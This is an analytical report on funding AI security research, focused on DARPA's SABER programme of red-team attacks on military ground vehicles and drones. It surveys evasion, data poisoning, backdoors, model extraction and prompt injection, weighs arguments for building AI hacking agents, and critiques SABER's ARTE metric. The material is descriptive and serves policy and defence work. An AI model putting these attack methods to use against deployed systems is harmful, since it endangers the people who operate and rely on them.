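# Organising attack and defence research on AI security: separate or joint programmes

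## What are attack research and defence research on AI systems, and how can they be separated?

AI security is the study of how people can deliberately make AI systems fail and how to stop them. Attack research finds, builds or measures ways to make a system fail or leak information. Defence research prevents, detects or limits such failures, or proves that they cannot occur under stated conditions. Public bodies fund both, sometimes in one programme and sometimes in two. At least one programme, SABER, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, funds attack research and excludes work on protection. Whether this separation makes sense depends a good deal on how closely the two kinds of work are connected.

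A camera system that copes badly with fog has a reliability problem, which becomes a security problem when somebody can cause the failure on purpose. *SABER*, DARPA's summary of the programme, makes the same distinction between natural drops in performance and deliberate manipulation.

Attack and defence research are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified more than a thousand published papers by their main contribution. A paper counted as attack if it chiefly identified, demonstrated, improved or evaluated a way of exploiting a weakness, and as defence if it chiefly prevented, detected, mitigated or certified against one. Papers with no dominant side went into a third category, along with surveys and benchmarks. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, Zhang counted techniques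 for evading facial recognition as attack because they defeat a recognition system, though the people who use them presumably see them as protection.

### One vehicle, two kinds of work

Suppose a driverless ground vehicle has to cross rough country. Its cameras feed a vision model, a program that has learned from example images to distinguish firm ground from ditches and rocks. Other software builds a map from the model's output, plans a route and sets the speed. Without touching any of this software, someone could alter the surroundings so that the model detects an obstacle where the way is clear, or classifies a drop as clear ground. The vehicle would then slow, stop or go where it shouldn't.

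Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, described a similar vehicle to prospective contractors. One team tries to raise the vehicle's average speed under autonomous control so that it reaches its goal, while the opposing team tries to lower that speed to stop it.

An attack researcher who works on the vehicle delivers a finding, which consists of the weakness and the details of the demonstration: how far the speed fell, in what light and on what ground, how often the attack worked, and how much the attackers knew beforehand. The finding does not by itself make the vehicle safer. A defence researcher delivers something the builder can put into the vehicle, such as a retrained model or a check that detects when the camera and the laser scanner disagree, plus evidence that it still works under attack.

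Attack claims and defence claims require different levels of proof. An attack claim, as Zhang puts it, need only be existential, while a defence claim is implicitly universal. For example, fooling one vehicle on one slope proves that a weakness exists, but any number of safe crossings would not prove that it has gone.

Attackers may have less of an advantage in the field than in research papers. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) gives the example of a mobile missile launcher whose owner paints a pattern on it to hide it from an image-recognition system. A single frame from one badly shaded angle could reveal the launcher, so the owner, who is the attacker here, has to fool the system every time. Most demonstrations so far also come from laboratories, where, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers have complete control over the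 data and access to the AI's inner workings. To decide whether to worry about an attack, an operator needs to know more than that it is possible.

### Kinds of attack and kinds of defence

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks by criteria including the stage at which the attacker acts and what the attacker controls.

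The altered hillside is an attack on inputs, which specialists call evasion. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters its input, often so slightly that a person notices nothing. Evasion needn't be sophisticated. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead the model. The attackers had used simple tricks like cropping, masking or blurring images, rather than the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

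An attack on training data, called poisoning, happens while the model is still learning. Crude poisoning makes the model worse at everything, and ordinary accuracy checks usually catch it. A backdoor is harder to catch because the model behaves normally until a particular pattern appears, then gives the answer the attacker chose. A vehicle with a backdoor could pass every driving trial and misread the ground only where that pattern lies.

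Attacks on secrets do not change the model's behaviour. An attacker who queries a model and studies its answers may learn whether a certain record was in the training data, reconstruct some of that data, or extract information about the model itself. Such theft could also help an attacker prepare an evasion attack on the vehicle, since the attacker can test inputs on a substitute model and an input that fools one model often fools another.

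Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data, a black-box attacker has little more than the model's answers, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Keeping the design secret gives little protection, at least for classifiers, since Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

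Defences are just as varied, and they tend to have drawbacks. Adversarial training hardens a model by training it on attacked examples with the correct labels. This usually lowers its accuracy on clean inputs, and generating the examples takes a lot of computing. Detection includes filters that remove suspicious samples from the training set and inspections of the finished model for backdoors. Many inspections are designed for triggers with a fixed pattern, but newer backdoors do not always use one.

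Some defences come with guarantees. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the model's most frequent answer, which yields a proof that no change below a certain size can flip that answer. Formal verification produces a proof by analysing the network mathematically. But smoothing certifies only some inputs, and verification scales badly to large networks. A proof also covers only the changes it describes, and an attacker may well make others. Widely used learning algorithms have no general security proof of the kind cryptographers often have, so engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

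Defenders can also change the system around the model. Lohn and Hoffman list redundant sensors, preprocessing of inputs, and ways of collecting data that make tampering harder. They observed in 2022 that less research went into these than into fixing the models themselves. The vehicle, for example, could carry a laser scanner and slow down whenever the scanner's readings conflict with the camera's. An attacker would then achieve less by fooling the vision model, even though it would be no harder to fool.

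### Why a model flaw resists patching

A typical software vulnerability is a programmer's mistake. Once someone finds it, the programmer changes a few lines and users install the patch. Trained models can rarely be fixed this way, because data shaped their behaviour and there is no faulty line to correct. The same parameters produce the vehicle's misjudgement of the altered hillside and its correct judgement of every other hillside.

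Retraining is the obvious alternative, but Lohn and Hoffman show that it can go badly. The winning entry in one competition to harden image classifiers fell from 79 to 62 per cent accuracy, needed additional training on over a billion images, and was still fooled by the same types of alteration more than half the time. OpenAI noticed a bug that affected GPT-3, then its flagship language model, but decided that the bug did not justify the estimated $4.6 million for retraining. Fixing one vulnerability can also create another. A defence against hiding a tank in an image may make it easier to trick the system into detecting tanks that aren't there. Similarly, a vehicle trained never to overlook a ditch might be easy to stop with false signs of one.

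Those figures are several years old, but the diagnosis still holds. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) see little progress on adversarial examples for image classifiers after more than a decade of study. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a similar view of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that a language model follows as if it were an instruction. Programmers have a dependable fix for SQL injection, the older database attack that the name recalls, but not for prompt injection. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls it a residual risk that no product can fully remove and that organisations have to manage through careful design, building and operation.

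The contrast with software is one of degree, though. Sinha and colleagues point to Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and to the Border Gateway Protocol, the insecure but entrenched system that routes traffic between the internet's networks. Neither problem has a general patch, so engineers block particular exploits where they can, make attacks harder and add layers of protection around the weak part. Engineers can also patch the ordinary code around an AI model, such as the server that stores the training images, as they would any other code.

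This changes what a funder gets from attack research. A good bug report on ordinary software often comes close to specifying the fix, while a good finding about the vehicle's vision model opens a research problem. If the attack programme doesn't fund work on that problem, someone else has to. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, raises the practical question of how a data scientist would "patch" a model if AI bug reports go to data scientists and ordinary ones go to software engineers.

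### AI as the target and AI as the tool

Much security work involves AI without being research on the security of AI. The preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a set of guidelines for organisations, separates securing AI systems from using AI in cyber defence and from thwarting attackers who use AI. Using a language model to hunt for bugs in a web browser is work on ordinary software, whereas attacking or defending a vehicle's vision model is work on the security of AI.

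Bastian classifies attacks by separating their effect from the route they take. For SABER, an attack counts if it makes an AI component fail, whether through hacking, electronic warfare or a doctored scene. An ordinary cyberattack carried out with AI's help does not count. Someone who breaks into a vehicle maker's server to poison the training images has therefore attacked an AI system, though by conventional means. Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that real adversaries target the weakest part of a system, regardless of whether it is "AI" or "software".

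Most of the bugs that AI tools find and repair in ordinary code have a local fix, so a programme's success with them is little evidence of how quickly anyone could repair the vision model.

### Research, testing and operations

The same trick on the same hillside can serve different purposes. A researcher wants to know whether it works and why, a tester wants to know whether it works on a particular vehicle about to go into service, and a soldier may want to use it to stop someone else's vehicle.

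Red teams and blue teams usually work in testing. A red team is authorised to act as an adversary against a system, and a blue team builds, runs or protects that system. Under the NIST definition that DARPA cites, a red team aims to improve security by showing what successful attacks do and what works for the defenders. A unit that attacks an enemy's vehicle does not aim to improve the vehicle's security, and it has a reason to keep the weakness secret.

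The same research can serve both attack and defence, so knowing that a programme does attack research is not enough to tell whose systems the results will protect or break. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists the Pentagon's office for operational testing and US Cyber Command among the intended recipients of the results. It also confirms that ways of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones are within scope.

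### Five things to separate or share

"Separate" can mean at least five things when people apply it to attack and defence. For the vehicle they look like this:

| | Separate | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The programme pays only for ways to mislead the vehicle | The programme pays for misleading it and for protecting it |
| Staff | The attackers never work on the vehicle's protection | The same engineers attack the vision model and retrain it |
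| Money | Attack and protection each have their own budget | One manager can move money from attack to protection |
| Information | The attackers see only how the vehicle behaves, and the builders see only that it failed | The attackers read the model's design, and the builders learn how each attack worked |
| Measure of success | Attackers do well when the speed falls, builders when it rises | Everyone does well when the repaired vehicle keeps its speed under a new attack |

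A programme can separate attack and defence research in some respects and combine them in others. SABER leaves defence out of its scope, yet the blue teams that supply the vehicles belong to the same programme as the attackers, and the two sides have opposite measures of success. DARPA promised full sharing inside the red team and no back-and-forth with the blue team, but it also expects feedback to reach the blue team and plans to vary how much the attackers know about their target. TrojAI, a US research programme on hidden backdoors in models, made a different separation, between building detectors and judging them. NIST (2025) published the test results, so the researchers who built the detectors were not the only judges of their own work.

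A manager could also put independent attackers inside a joint programme. One budget would pay for everything, but the attackers would come from another organisation and earn credit only for slowing the vehicle down. Afterwards they would have to give the builders a full account and make a new attack on the repaired model. Conversely, two programmes with separate budgets might employ people who share a laboratory and discuss everything with each other. Their attackers would be less independent than those in the joint programme, even though the two programmes are formally separate.

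Separation most easily spoils the test when it applies to information. Attackers who know nothing about the vehicle's protections may resemble a realistic enemy, but their failure is little evidence that a better-informed enemy would fail. Vassilev and colleagues want new defences tested against strong adaptive attacks, which are designed by someone who knows the defence and works around it. The builders therefore have to share their design with the attackers, even if the two sides have separate staff, money and scores.

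## What does a programme that funds attacks but not defence look like?

SABER is a two-year programme in which DARPA pays companies to develop attacks on AI-enabled military vehicles and then tests those attacks in the field. The vehicles come from other US government-funded research projects. DARPA hopes the programme will eventually give soldiers more trustworthy equipment, but SABER itself does not fund any work to make vehicles harder to attack.

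### From the laboratory to the field

DARPA first described SABER publicly in *Future Program* (2025), a notice to industry issued that January. DARPA cited laboratory demonstrations of attacks going back to 2014, but it knew of no established effort to test deployed military systems for the same weaknesses, and concluded that the operational risks were unknown. On its programme page, DARPA describes them as "largely unknown".

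In the announcement that invited bids, Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, criticises two shortcuts in the earlier research. One is to assume that the attacker has access to the model's input and its weights, the numbers set during training. A real attacker would have to steal the weights or do without them, and would need a way to get the attack in front of the sensors. The other shortcut is to test an attack on single images. If the attack is a misleading printed pattern, a camera on a moving vehicle records it from changing distances and angles, through weather and glare, and the sensor's processing may remove the details that made it work. Bastian therefore treats the published results as an upper bound on how well attacks work. Attacks may be less effective in the field, but how much less is an open question.

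The Pentagon's routine for testing ordinary cybersecurity has six steps, according to slides that Bastian showed to bidders, from working out a system's security requirements to a full assessment by people acting as the adversary. The AI equivalent covers only the first three, ending with isolated searches for vulnerabilities. Bastian attributes this to a lack of adequate attack tools, procedures for using them, a testing ground for combined digital and physical attacks, and guidelines for certifying AI red teams. SABER is meant to produce one working red team that others can copy, with a toolkit that outlasts the programme. Bastian would eventually like software that recommends which attacks to try on a system, given a description of it.

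Bastian's hypothesis for the programme is therefore that a red team with state-of-the-art attack tools and new procedures will assess battlefield systems more effectively than one without them. He could confirm this even if no vehicle became safer.

### The attackers and their targets

SABER has three technical teams, and DARPA invited bids for only one, the research contractors who supply the attacks. Bastian wanted several contractors to develop techniques and tools. For example, one might offer a glare-resistant material for printing misleading patterns, and another might offer a way to break into the store of images used to retrain a vehicle's model. One more contractor would combine everything into a single toolkit. This takes substantial work because a radio jammer and a printed pattern have little in common, and an attack that works on a computer may not work when printed and placed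 in a field.

A government team then uses the toolkit. Its members may come from national laboratories, government-sponsored research centres and elsewhere in government. They plan the exercises, develop procedures, carry out the attacks and tell the contractors how useful the tools were. DARPA counts the contractors and the government team together as the red team. It wanted to assemble that team itself from the winning bids, so that a company with a single speciality could compete.

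The government team helps to make the attacks, carries them out and measures how much they would matter in a real operation. SABER therefore lacks the clear separation between builders and judges that TrojAI had.

The blue teams are existing projects of DARPA or other government bodies, and SABER's call for bids was closed to them in that role.

### Two exercises

In the first exercise, the teams compete over the off-road vehicle's average speed. The second uses a helicopter-style drone on reconnaissance or strike missions. Electronic warfare, which jams or deceives equipment with radio and other directed energy, can cut the drone off from its human controller, so the blue team is adding AI that lets the drone finish the mission alone. The red team tries to lower the share of missions that succeed.

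These two systems differ in ways that matter to an attacker. Bastian expects the ground vehicle to carry optical and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, a laser scanner and radar, while the drone will probably have only cameras. The vehicle also follows fairly predictable paths, so an attacker can guess where to put a misleading pattern, whereas the drone can come from any direction. Bastian infers that methods that work on both should also work on new battlefield systems. That is plausible for similar machines, but two systems provide only limited evidence about others.

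Both systems use discriminative AI, which interprets data rather than generating text or images, so SABER excludes language models. Its targets include much more than the model that interprets the camera's pictures. On a diagram of a typical system, Bastian marks eight points of attack, from the surroundings and sensors, through the database and training process, to the model in use. For instance, an attacker could alter the terrain so that the vehicle collects misleading pictures and later learns from them. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complained that security work had focused too much on the model alone.

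The exercises include a working retraining process, so the red team can try to poison it. DARPA gave contractors no guarantee that a blue team would train on their poisoned data, which seems right because a real attacker has no guarantee either. It also told them to plan for several sensors, since fooling the camera alone may not be enough.

How much the attackers get to know is less settled. In the announcement, Bastian ruled out giving them passwords, preinstalled backdoors or a look at the model's weights before an attack. DARPA later told bidders that it planned experiments at several levels of access, from white-box to what it called "hidden-box". Comparing those levels could show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge.

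Each exercise lasts nine months and has four week-long experiments, in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. In month 1 the government team uses only existing tools and procedures, to establish a baseline. The team starts using the contractors' new tools in month 3, and any improvement over the baseline is supposed to reflect what those tools add.

Some of the improvement may come from practice, because by month 9 the red team will have spent most of a year studying the same system. Bastian also plans to make the ground vehicle's surroundings more difficult as the experiments go on, so an attack could look stronger in month 9 because the vehicle was already performing poorly. A second red team with the old tools and equal practice would help separate these effects, but the published design does not include one.

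### What DARPA ruled out

One prospective bidder asked whether SABER covered only attack methods or also vulnerability evaluation and defence. DARPA answered that SABER covers vulnerability assessment but "is not interested in defense". Another asked about making the blue team more robust, and DARPA ruled that out of scope as well. It replied "Not directly" to a question about using AI-enabled hardware to detect and mitigate vulnerabilities.

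Vulnerability assessment includes much that a defender would want. If the red team lays misleading patterns on a slope, SABER will pay to find out how much the vehicle slows down, from which angles the patterns work and whether they survive rain. It will also pay to make the attacks more robust. It will not pay to make the vehicle more robust, for example by retraining the vision model on pictures of those patterns or building a check that compares the camera with the laser scanner.

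Bastian allows a contractor to hack into a vehicle and change the model's weights or its sensor input so that the vehicle steers wrongly. Taking over the steering directly is out of scope, even though the outcome might be the same. SABER's results will therefore not amount to a full security assessment, since an enemy would take over the steering directly if that were easier.

DARPA's exclusion of defence is not absolute. When the bidder asked about making the blue team more robust, DARPA added that sharing feedback with the blue team "certainly will happen". The blue teams have their own funding and engineers, so they could use that feedback to make repairs outside SABER. In its answer, DARPA did not say when they will receive the feedback, how detailed it will be or who will pay for acting on it. Bastian's slides show two feedback loops from the experiments, one to the attack procedures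 and the other to researchers who develop attack tools, but neither goes to the people who build the vehicles.

The drone's blue team is already hardening it against electronic warfare, which is defence research of a sort but deals with a different threat. An AI system that keeps the drone flying when the enemy jams its radio link may still mistake a decoy for its target, and the added autonomy gives an attacker something new to mislead.

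It is less clear who would repair the ground vehicle. One bidder assumed that it came from RACER, DARPA's programme for off-road driving, and DARPA answered the question without confirming or correcting this. The guess fits Bastian's request that contractors budget for four trips to Seattle, where RACER research at the University of Washington gave rise to a company called Overland AI. But DARPA announced in *RACER's finish line* (January 2026) that RACER was ending. If the vehicle comes from RACER, SABER's feedback may have to go to a company or an army unit that has taken over the software, and someone would have to find new money for repairs.

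The engineering might be the easier part. RACER's manager, Stuart Young, reported that his team could retrain a model for new terrain in a day instead of the usual weeks. Removing a weakness that an intelligent opponent is trying to preserve is harder, for the same reasons that any trained model is difficult to patch.

### How DARPA measures success

DARPA will judge SABER by a single number, the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric, or ARTE:

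ARTE = 1/(θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

Bastian defines the symbols in the announcement as follows:

- P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. A value of 1 means that the attack had no effect, and 0 means that it stopped the system completely.
- T is the time needed to generate and deliver the attack, scaled so that the maximum is 1.
- C is the cost of generating and delivering the attack, scaled in the same way.
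- θP, θT and θC are weights for the importance of performance, time and cost.

Lower values of P, T and C all raise ARTE, so the red team scores higher by causing more damage, working faster or spending less. How time and cost are scaled depends on the baseline experiment in each exercise. The weights may change between exercises, because speed of attack could matter more in one operation than in another. On the slides, Bastian says the weights sum to one.

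If an attack leaves the ground vehicle with 80 per cent of its normal speed, takes 60 per cent of the maximum time and costs half the maximum, then P = 0.8, T = 0.6 and C = 0.5. With equal weights of one third, the denominator is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.633, and ARTE is 1.58.

DARPA expects ARTE to exceed the baseline by 10 per cent in month 3, 20 per cent in month 6 and 40 per cent in month 9. If the baseline is 1.58, the final target is 2.21. The red team could reach it by slowing the vehicle to about 26 per cent of its normal speed, using the same time and money as before. Alternatively, it could leave P at 0.8 and roughly halve T and C. With T = 0.3 and C = 0.25, ARTE is 2.22, even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than it did at the start.

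This could reasonably be counted as progress. More adversaries can afford a cheap attack, and a fast one is more useful in battle, so cost and speed are both relevant to an operator's risk. But equal weights can produce odd rankings. An attack that has no effect (P = 1) would score 2.5 if its time and cost were each a tenth of the maximum, while one that stops the vehicle completely at the maximum time and cost would score only 1.5.

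A heavier weight on performance would fix this. If θP is 0.8 and the other weights are 0.1 each, the useless attack scores 1.22 and the devastating one scores 5. DARPA would presumably choose sensible weights, and it might not count a harmless attack as an attack. Still, if DARPA announced that ARTE had risen by 40 per cent, readers would not learn much about the danger to the vehicle unless DARPA also published P and the weights.

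For the drone, the slides give P as N/B, where B is the mission success rate and N is the mission failure rate, which conflicts with the announcement's definition. Suppose a drone normally completes 90 per cent of its missions and completes 30 per cent under attack. P is then 30/90, or 0.33, by the announcement's definition, but 70/90, or 0.78, by the slides' formula. A weaker attack that left the success rate at 80 per cent would give 0.89 by the announcement and 0.22 by the slides, so under the slides' formula the red team would score better for doing less damage. The formula is probably a slip, because elsewhere on the same slide Bastian describes N as the blue system's performance under attack, which agrees with the announcement.

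He also calls the inverse of the metric, 1/ARTE, a proxy for operational security risk. But 1/ARTE is the metric's denominator, which falls as attacks become stronger, faster or cheaper, so a low value would have to mean a high risk.

The formula has no term for repairs, and a repair would lower the score. If the blue team in the first example used its feedback to stop the attack from slowing the vehicle, P would rise from 0.8 to 1 and ARTE would fall from 1.58 to 1.43. The red team could make up for that by finding another attack, which might usefully test the repair, but it would get no credit for prompting the repair. Bidders had to think in these terms from the beginning, because Bastian required proposals for attack techniques to explain how each technique would affect performance, cost and time.

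### Awards and timetable

DARPA had told bidders to plan for a start in early November 2025, with a limited budget. The deadline for proposals moved from 6 May to 3 June 2025, according to the federal listing for Bastian's announcement. The first known contracts began on 1 February 2026, about three months later than planned.

Lockheed Martin's contract is worth up to $4,699,075 and ends on 31 January 2028, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), an entry in a database of government contracts. The award notice for Bastian's programme puts BAE Systems' contract at $3,888,370, and HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026) lists the same two-year period. DARPA received 51 bids. It pays the companies' costs plus a fixed fee because it considers the research too uncertain to price in advance.

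On 4 May 2026 a third company, Kitware (2026), announced a two-year contract worth $4 million, without giving a start date. It is developing physical attacks, and its partner, Scientific Systems Company, has experience in autonomous systems. The three awards total about $12.6 million. SABER probably costs more, because this total excludes the government team and the blue teams, and there may be other contractors.

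Some descriptions of the awards make SABER sound like a defence programme, but they don't change what DARPA put in scope. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) has "defend" in its title but describes the development of tools for assessing AI systems. Kitware promises techniques "to protect against advanced adversarial attacks", then explains that it is leading the development of such attacks. The companies may mean that finding weaknesses will help someone protect the systems later.

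The announcement sets out a 24-month schedule, which fits the Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems contracts exactly. If month 1 is February 2026, the dates are these:

| Programme month | Calendar date | Planned activity | ARTE target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | February–May 2026 | Preparation | None |
| 5 | June 2026 | Ground vehicle, experiment 1 | Baseline |
| 7 | August 2026 | Ground vehicle, experiment 2 | 10% above baseline |
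| 10 | November 2026 | Ground vehicle, experiment 3 | 20% above baseline |
| 13 | February 2027 | Ground vehicle, experiment 4 | 40% above baseline |
| 14 | March 2027 | Drone, experiment 1 | New baseline |
| 16 | May 2027 | Drone, experiment 2 | 10% above baseline |
| 19 | August 2027 | Drone, experiment 3 | 20% above baseline |
| 22 | November 2027 | Drone, experiment 4 | 40% above baseline |
| 23–24 | December 2027–January 2028 | Final deliverables | None |

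December 2026 is month 11 on this count, between the third and fourth experiments on the ground vehicle and three months before the first drone experiment would take place. Under the original plan for a November 2025 start, it would have been month 14, when the first drone experiment was due. The actual dates may differ again, particularly if Kitware or another contractor started later than February.

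DARPA does not appear to have published results from any of the experiments. Contractors need its approval before they publish, so the lack of published results is little evidence about whether the exercises are on schedule or how well the attacks have worked.

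## Why do public funders leave out defence, or leave out attack?

DARPA excluded defence from SABER in a one-sentence answer to a bidder and gave no reason. In other documents it explains why the Pentagon needs attack research, but that need doesn't necessarily justify excluding defence. SABER's design and other funders' practices suggest several possible reasons for the exclusion. Most of them justify some separation between attack and defence research, but usually less than leaving defence out of the programme.

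### Measuring the risk first

DARPA's stated reason for its attack research is that nobody knows how large the risks are. In his announcement, Bastian worries that laboratory attacks may make the Pentagon less willing to adopt AI, even though those attacks may work less well in the field. A field test could therefore show either that a system is safe enough to use or that it is too vulnerable.

It is sensible to delay funding for defences until someone has measured how much harm the attacks do, though DARPA does not make this argument. Suppose that misleading patterns on a slope slow the vehicle by 30 per cent in simulation but only 2 per cent in real rain and glare. If retraining the vision model to ignore them slows the vehicle by 5 per cent everywhere, the operator should leave the model alone. McDaniel and Koushanfar (2023) make a similar point about ordinary software in *Secure and Trustworthy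 Computing 2.0*, a vision statement for a security research programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Researchers now report more bugs than vendors have the resources to fix, so vendors need attack research to learn which bugs matter.

This justifies doing the attacks first, but not leaving repairs out altogether, particularly on SABER's timetable. The programme takes two years, and DARPA wants to assess systems that could be deployed within one to three years. If repairs don't start until the final results are in, some vehicles may already be in service with weaknesses that the red team found long before. DARPA could have used the first exercise to find the serious weaknesses and then paid for work on those alone. An operator also needs to know how much risk remains once the vehicle has some protection, which tests of an unprotected vehicle can't measure.

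### Independent testers

People who test their own repairs to a vehicle have an incentive to test them gently, and even in good faith they may overlook attacks they didn't plan for. This is an obvious reason to keep attackers out of repair work, but DARPA does not give it as a reason for SABER's scope, and SABER's testers also help build the attacks.

*Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), explicitly requires the attack and defence teams to be independent. ARIA offers £20 million for three to six blue teams, which build secure software, and one red team, which attacks it. An organisation may apply for both roles but hold only one. The blue teams receive research funding, while the red team works under a service contract with payments tied to its deliverables.

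Independence requires separate teams, but those teams can work in the same programme and needn't hide their work from each other. ARIA, for example, lets the red team watch the blue teams throughout development. It sees a danger in this closeness, though, so it rejects proposals that treat the red team mainly as an embedded adviser.

Separate funding for attackers would add some protection. The manager of a joint programme chooses the attackers, pays them and probably hopes that the systems they attack will succeed. Attackers with a different funder would have less reason to please that manager. But that funder could be a testing office that pays for a few weeks of attacks on each finished system, rather than a whole research programme that excludes defence.

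### Scarce people and small budgets

DARPA warned bidders that SABER's budget was limited. It did not say that attack specialists were too scarce to spare for defence, but there is some evidence of a shortage. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) draws on a consultation with researchers and funders in ten countries. It reports that few people have both machine-learning and operational security skills, and that well-resourced laboratories attract them with better pay and computing. McDaniel and Koushanfar argue that grants for attack research would train more people in the offensive skills that industry and government badly want.

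A funder with little money and few specialists has good reason to concentrate both. But defence needs the same scarce specialists, since someone who understands both a vehicle's vision model and its radio link would be as useful to the vehicle's builder as to an attacker. Defence teams can also share attackers. ARIA expects its single red team to work with three to five blue teams at once, for £2–3 million in total, or 10–15 per cent of the budget.

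A small budget forces a funder to leave something out, but the funder still chooses what. DARPA could have dropped the drone exercise and spent the savings on repairing the ground vehicle, though it would then have learned less about whether attacks carry over from one system to another. Choosing breadth over repair may well have been right for DARPA's purposes.

### Defence on another budget

The drone's builders already have money to harden it against electronic warfare, and DARPA has funded defences for AI models before. *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme that released open-source tools with which developers could learn defensive techniques and test their products against simulated attacks. DARPA's lack of interest in defence is therefore limited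 to SABER. The agency may reasonably think that SABER should do the work nobody else was funding, although it has not said so.

That would justify separate money, provided the other budget still exists when the findings arrive and covers the same weakness. GARD's tools might help an engineer who already has time to work on the vehicle, but someone else would have to fund that time. RACER may not be able to, if the ground vehicle comes from that programme. *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* (Daigle, 2026) quotes RACER's manager as saying that the programme's end leaves "a lot of commercial opportunity for private equity". Investors might pay for repairs that customers demand, but they have less reason to pay for resistance to an attack that customers aren't allowed to know about.

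RACER vehicles may have stayed in trials for longer than that suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a mid-October exercise at Fort Knox in which four vehicles searched for simulated enemies, with more tests planned for December. But funding to try out new missions may not cover fixing the vision model.

Before a funder relies on another budget to pay for repairs, it could ask whoever controls that budget to set aside the money. DARPA has not said publicly whether it did this for SABER.

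### Clearances and closed test sites

DARPA runs SABER at the Secret level, and everyone in the field exercises needs a security clearance. A lead contractor must have at least three cleared US citizens in key management positions and a plan for approved premises within 90 days of the award. The attacks also require sites where people can safely jam radios, break into networks and drive an autonomous vehicle into dangerous situations, and Bastian says the Pentagon lacks such sites.

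These requirements explain why SABER involves few people, but not why those people should do no defence. The vehicle's builders also need to know what went wrong, and some of them will need clearances to find out. If anything, a closed site is a good place to combine attack and defence, because the attackers, the vehicle and the system for retraining its model are all there for one week. Trying a quick repair then would be much cheaper than bringing everyone back later.

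Secrecy is a better reason for keeping certain people out. Each extra researcher who learns the details of an attack might leak them, and academic defence researchers usually want to publish. But much of the work could happen in unclassified settings. DARPA told one bidder that contractors could probably do "a good amount" of the research there between exercises. A defence researcher might need only a description of the type of error the vehicle made, not the exact pattern that misled it.

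### Use against an enemy's AI

Besides testing American vehicles, SABER may develop attacks on an enemy's drones. Bastian spoke to SIGNAL Media about what someone would need to consider to "defeat or protect and safeguard" an AI system. Much of SABER's design suits both purposes. The announcement favours attackers who need little access to their target, which makes tests of American vehicles more realistic but would also be necessary against a foreign drone. DARPA wants attacks that work on a variety of systems, and it scores proposals partly on whether they support its mission of creating "technological surprise for national security".

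If American researchers published a general defence for vision models, the builders of enemy drones could use it too. An attack is also more useful to a military if fewer people know how to stop it. These would be coherent reasons for DARPA to exclude defence, though DARPA does not give them. They would justify secrecy, and perhaps separate funding for work aimed only at foreign systems.

A government's wish to keep an attack for its own use would not justify leaving American vehicles unrepaired. An enemy may find the same weakness independently, and the more widely an attack works, the more likely it is to work on one's own equipment. The government has to weigh the value of keeping such an attack against the danger to its own forces. It can make that decision for each particular finding while still funding defence.

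### Do defenders need attack research?

A broader argument for attack research is that defenders need it. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The paper is about using AI to attack ordinary software, but much the same argument supports funding research on attacks against AI systems.

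They start from the cost of hacking. A sophisticated attack used to take months of skilled work, so criminals concentrated on valuable victims or used crude tools on everyone else. AI agents make tailored attacks cheap. If an attempt costs $1 and a success brings in $5,000, an attacker profits if more than one attempt in 5,000 succeeds, so even an agent that usually fails can do a lot of damage.

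Zhuo and colleagues argue that developers can't prevent attacks by making their models refuse harmful requests, because attackers can download models whose weights are public, remove the safeguards and run them privately. They conclude that defenders should build strong attacking agents themselves and learn from them how attacks will happen.

The obvious objection is that these agents would be extremely useful to criminals. Zhuo and colleagues propose to confine them to audited replicas of real systems, cut off from the internet, and to release more capable versions in stages. Engineers would turn the agents' records of successful attacks into patches, tests and separate agents that can only defend. But Zhuo and colleagues also argue that existing access controls fail because restricted models leak or other people rebuild them, which weakens their own plan because an attacking agent could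 leak too. They concede that it would be very hard to ensure that only responsible researchers use such capabilities.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends largely on how far behind the criminals are. If they will soon have equally good agents, a leak does limited harm and the early warning is valuable. If they are years behind, the defenders may be building the weapon they fear. The answer is also likely to differ between kinds of attack, because a method that needs a jammer and a specially printed hillside is harder to copy than a program.

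Security researchers were arguing for attack research before AI agents became capable hackers. Drawing on a 2023 workshop with 87 participants, McDaniel and Koushanfar argue that attacks improve existing defences, help to rank risks and teach defence researchers what threats they face. Their main example is kCTF, a Google programme that pays hackers up to $133,337 for breaking into a copy of its internal set-up. Google pays even when the vulnerability is already public, because it wants to learn new ways of exploiting vulnerabilities. It then improves its defences, which the hackers have to find a way round.

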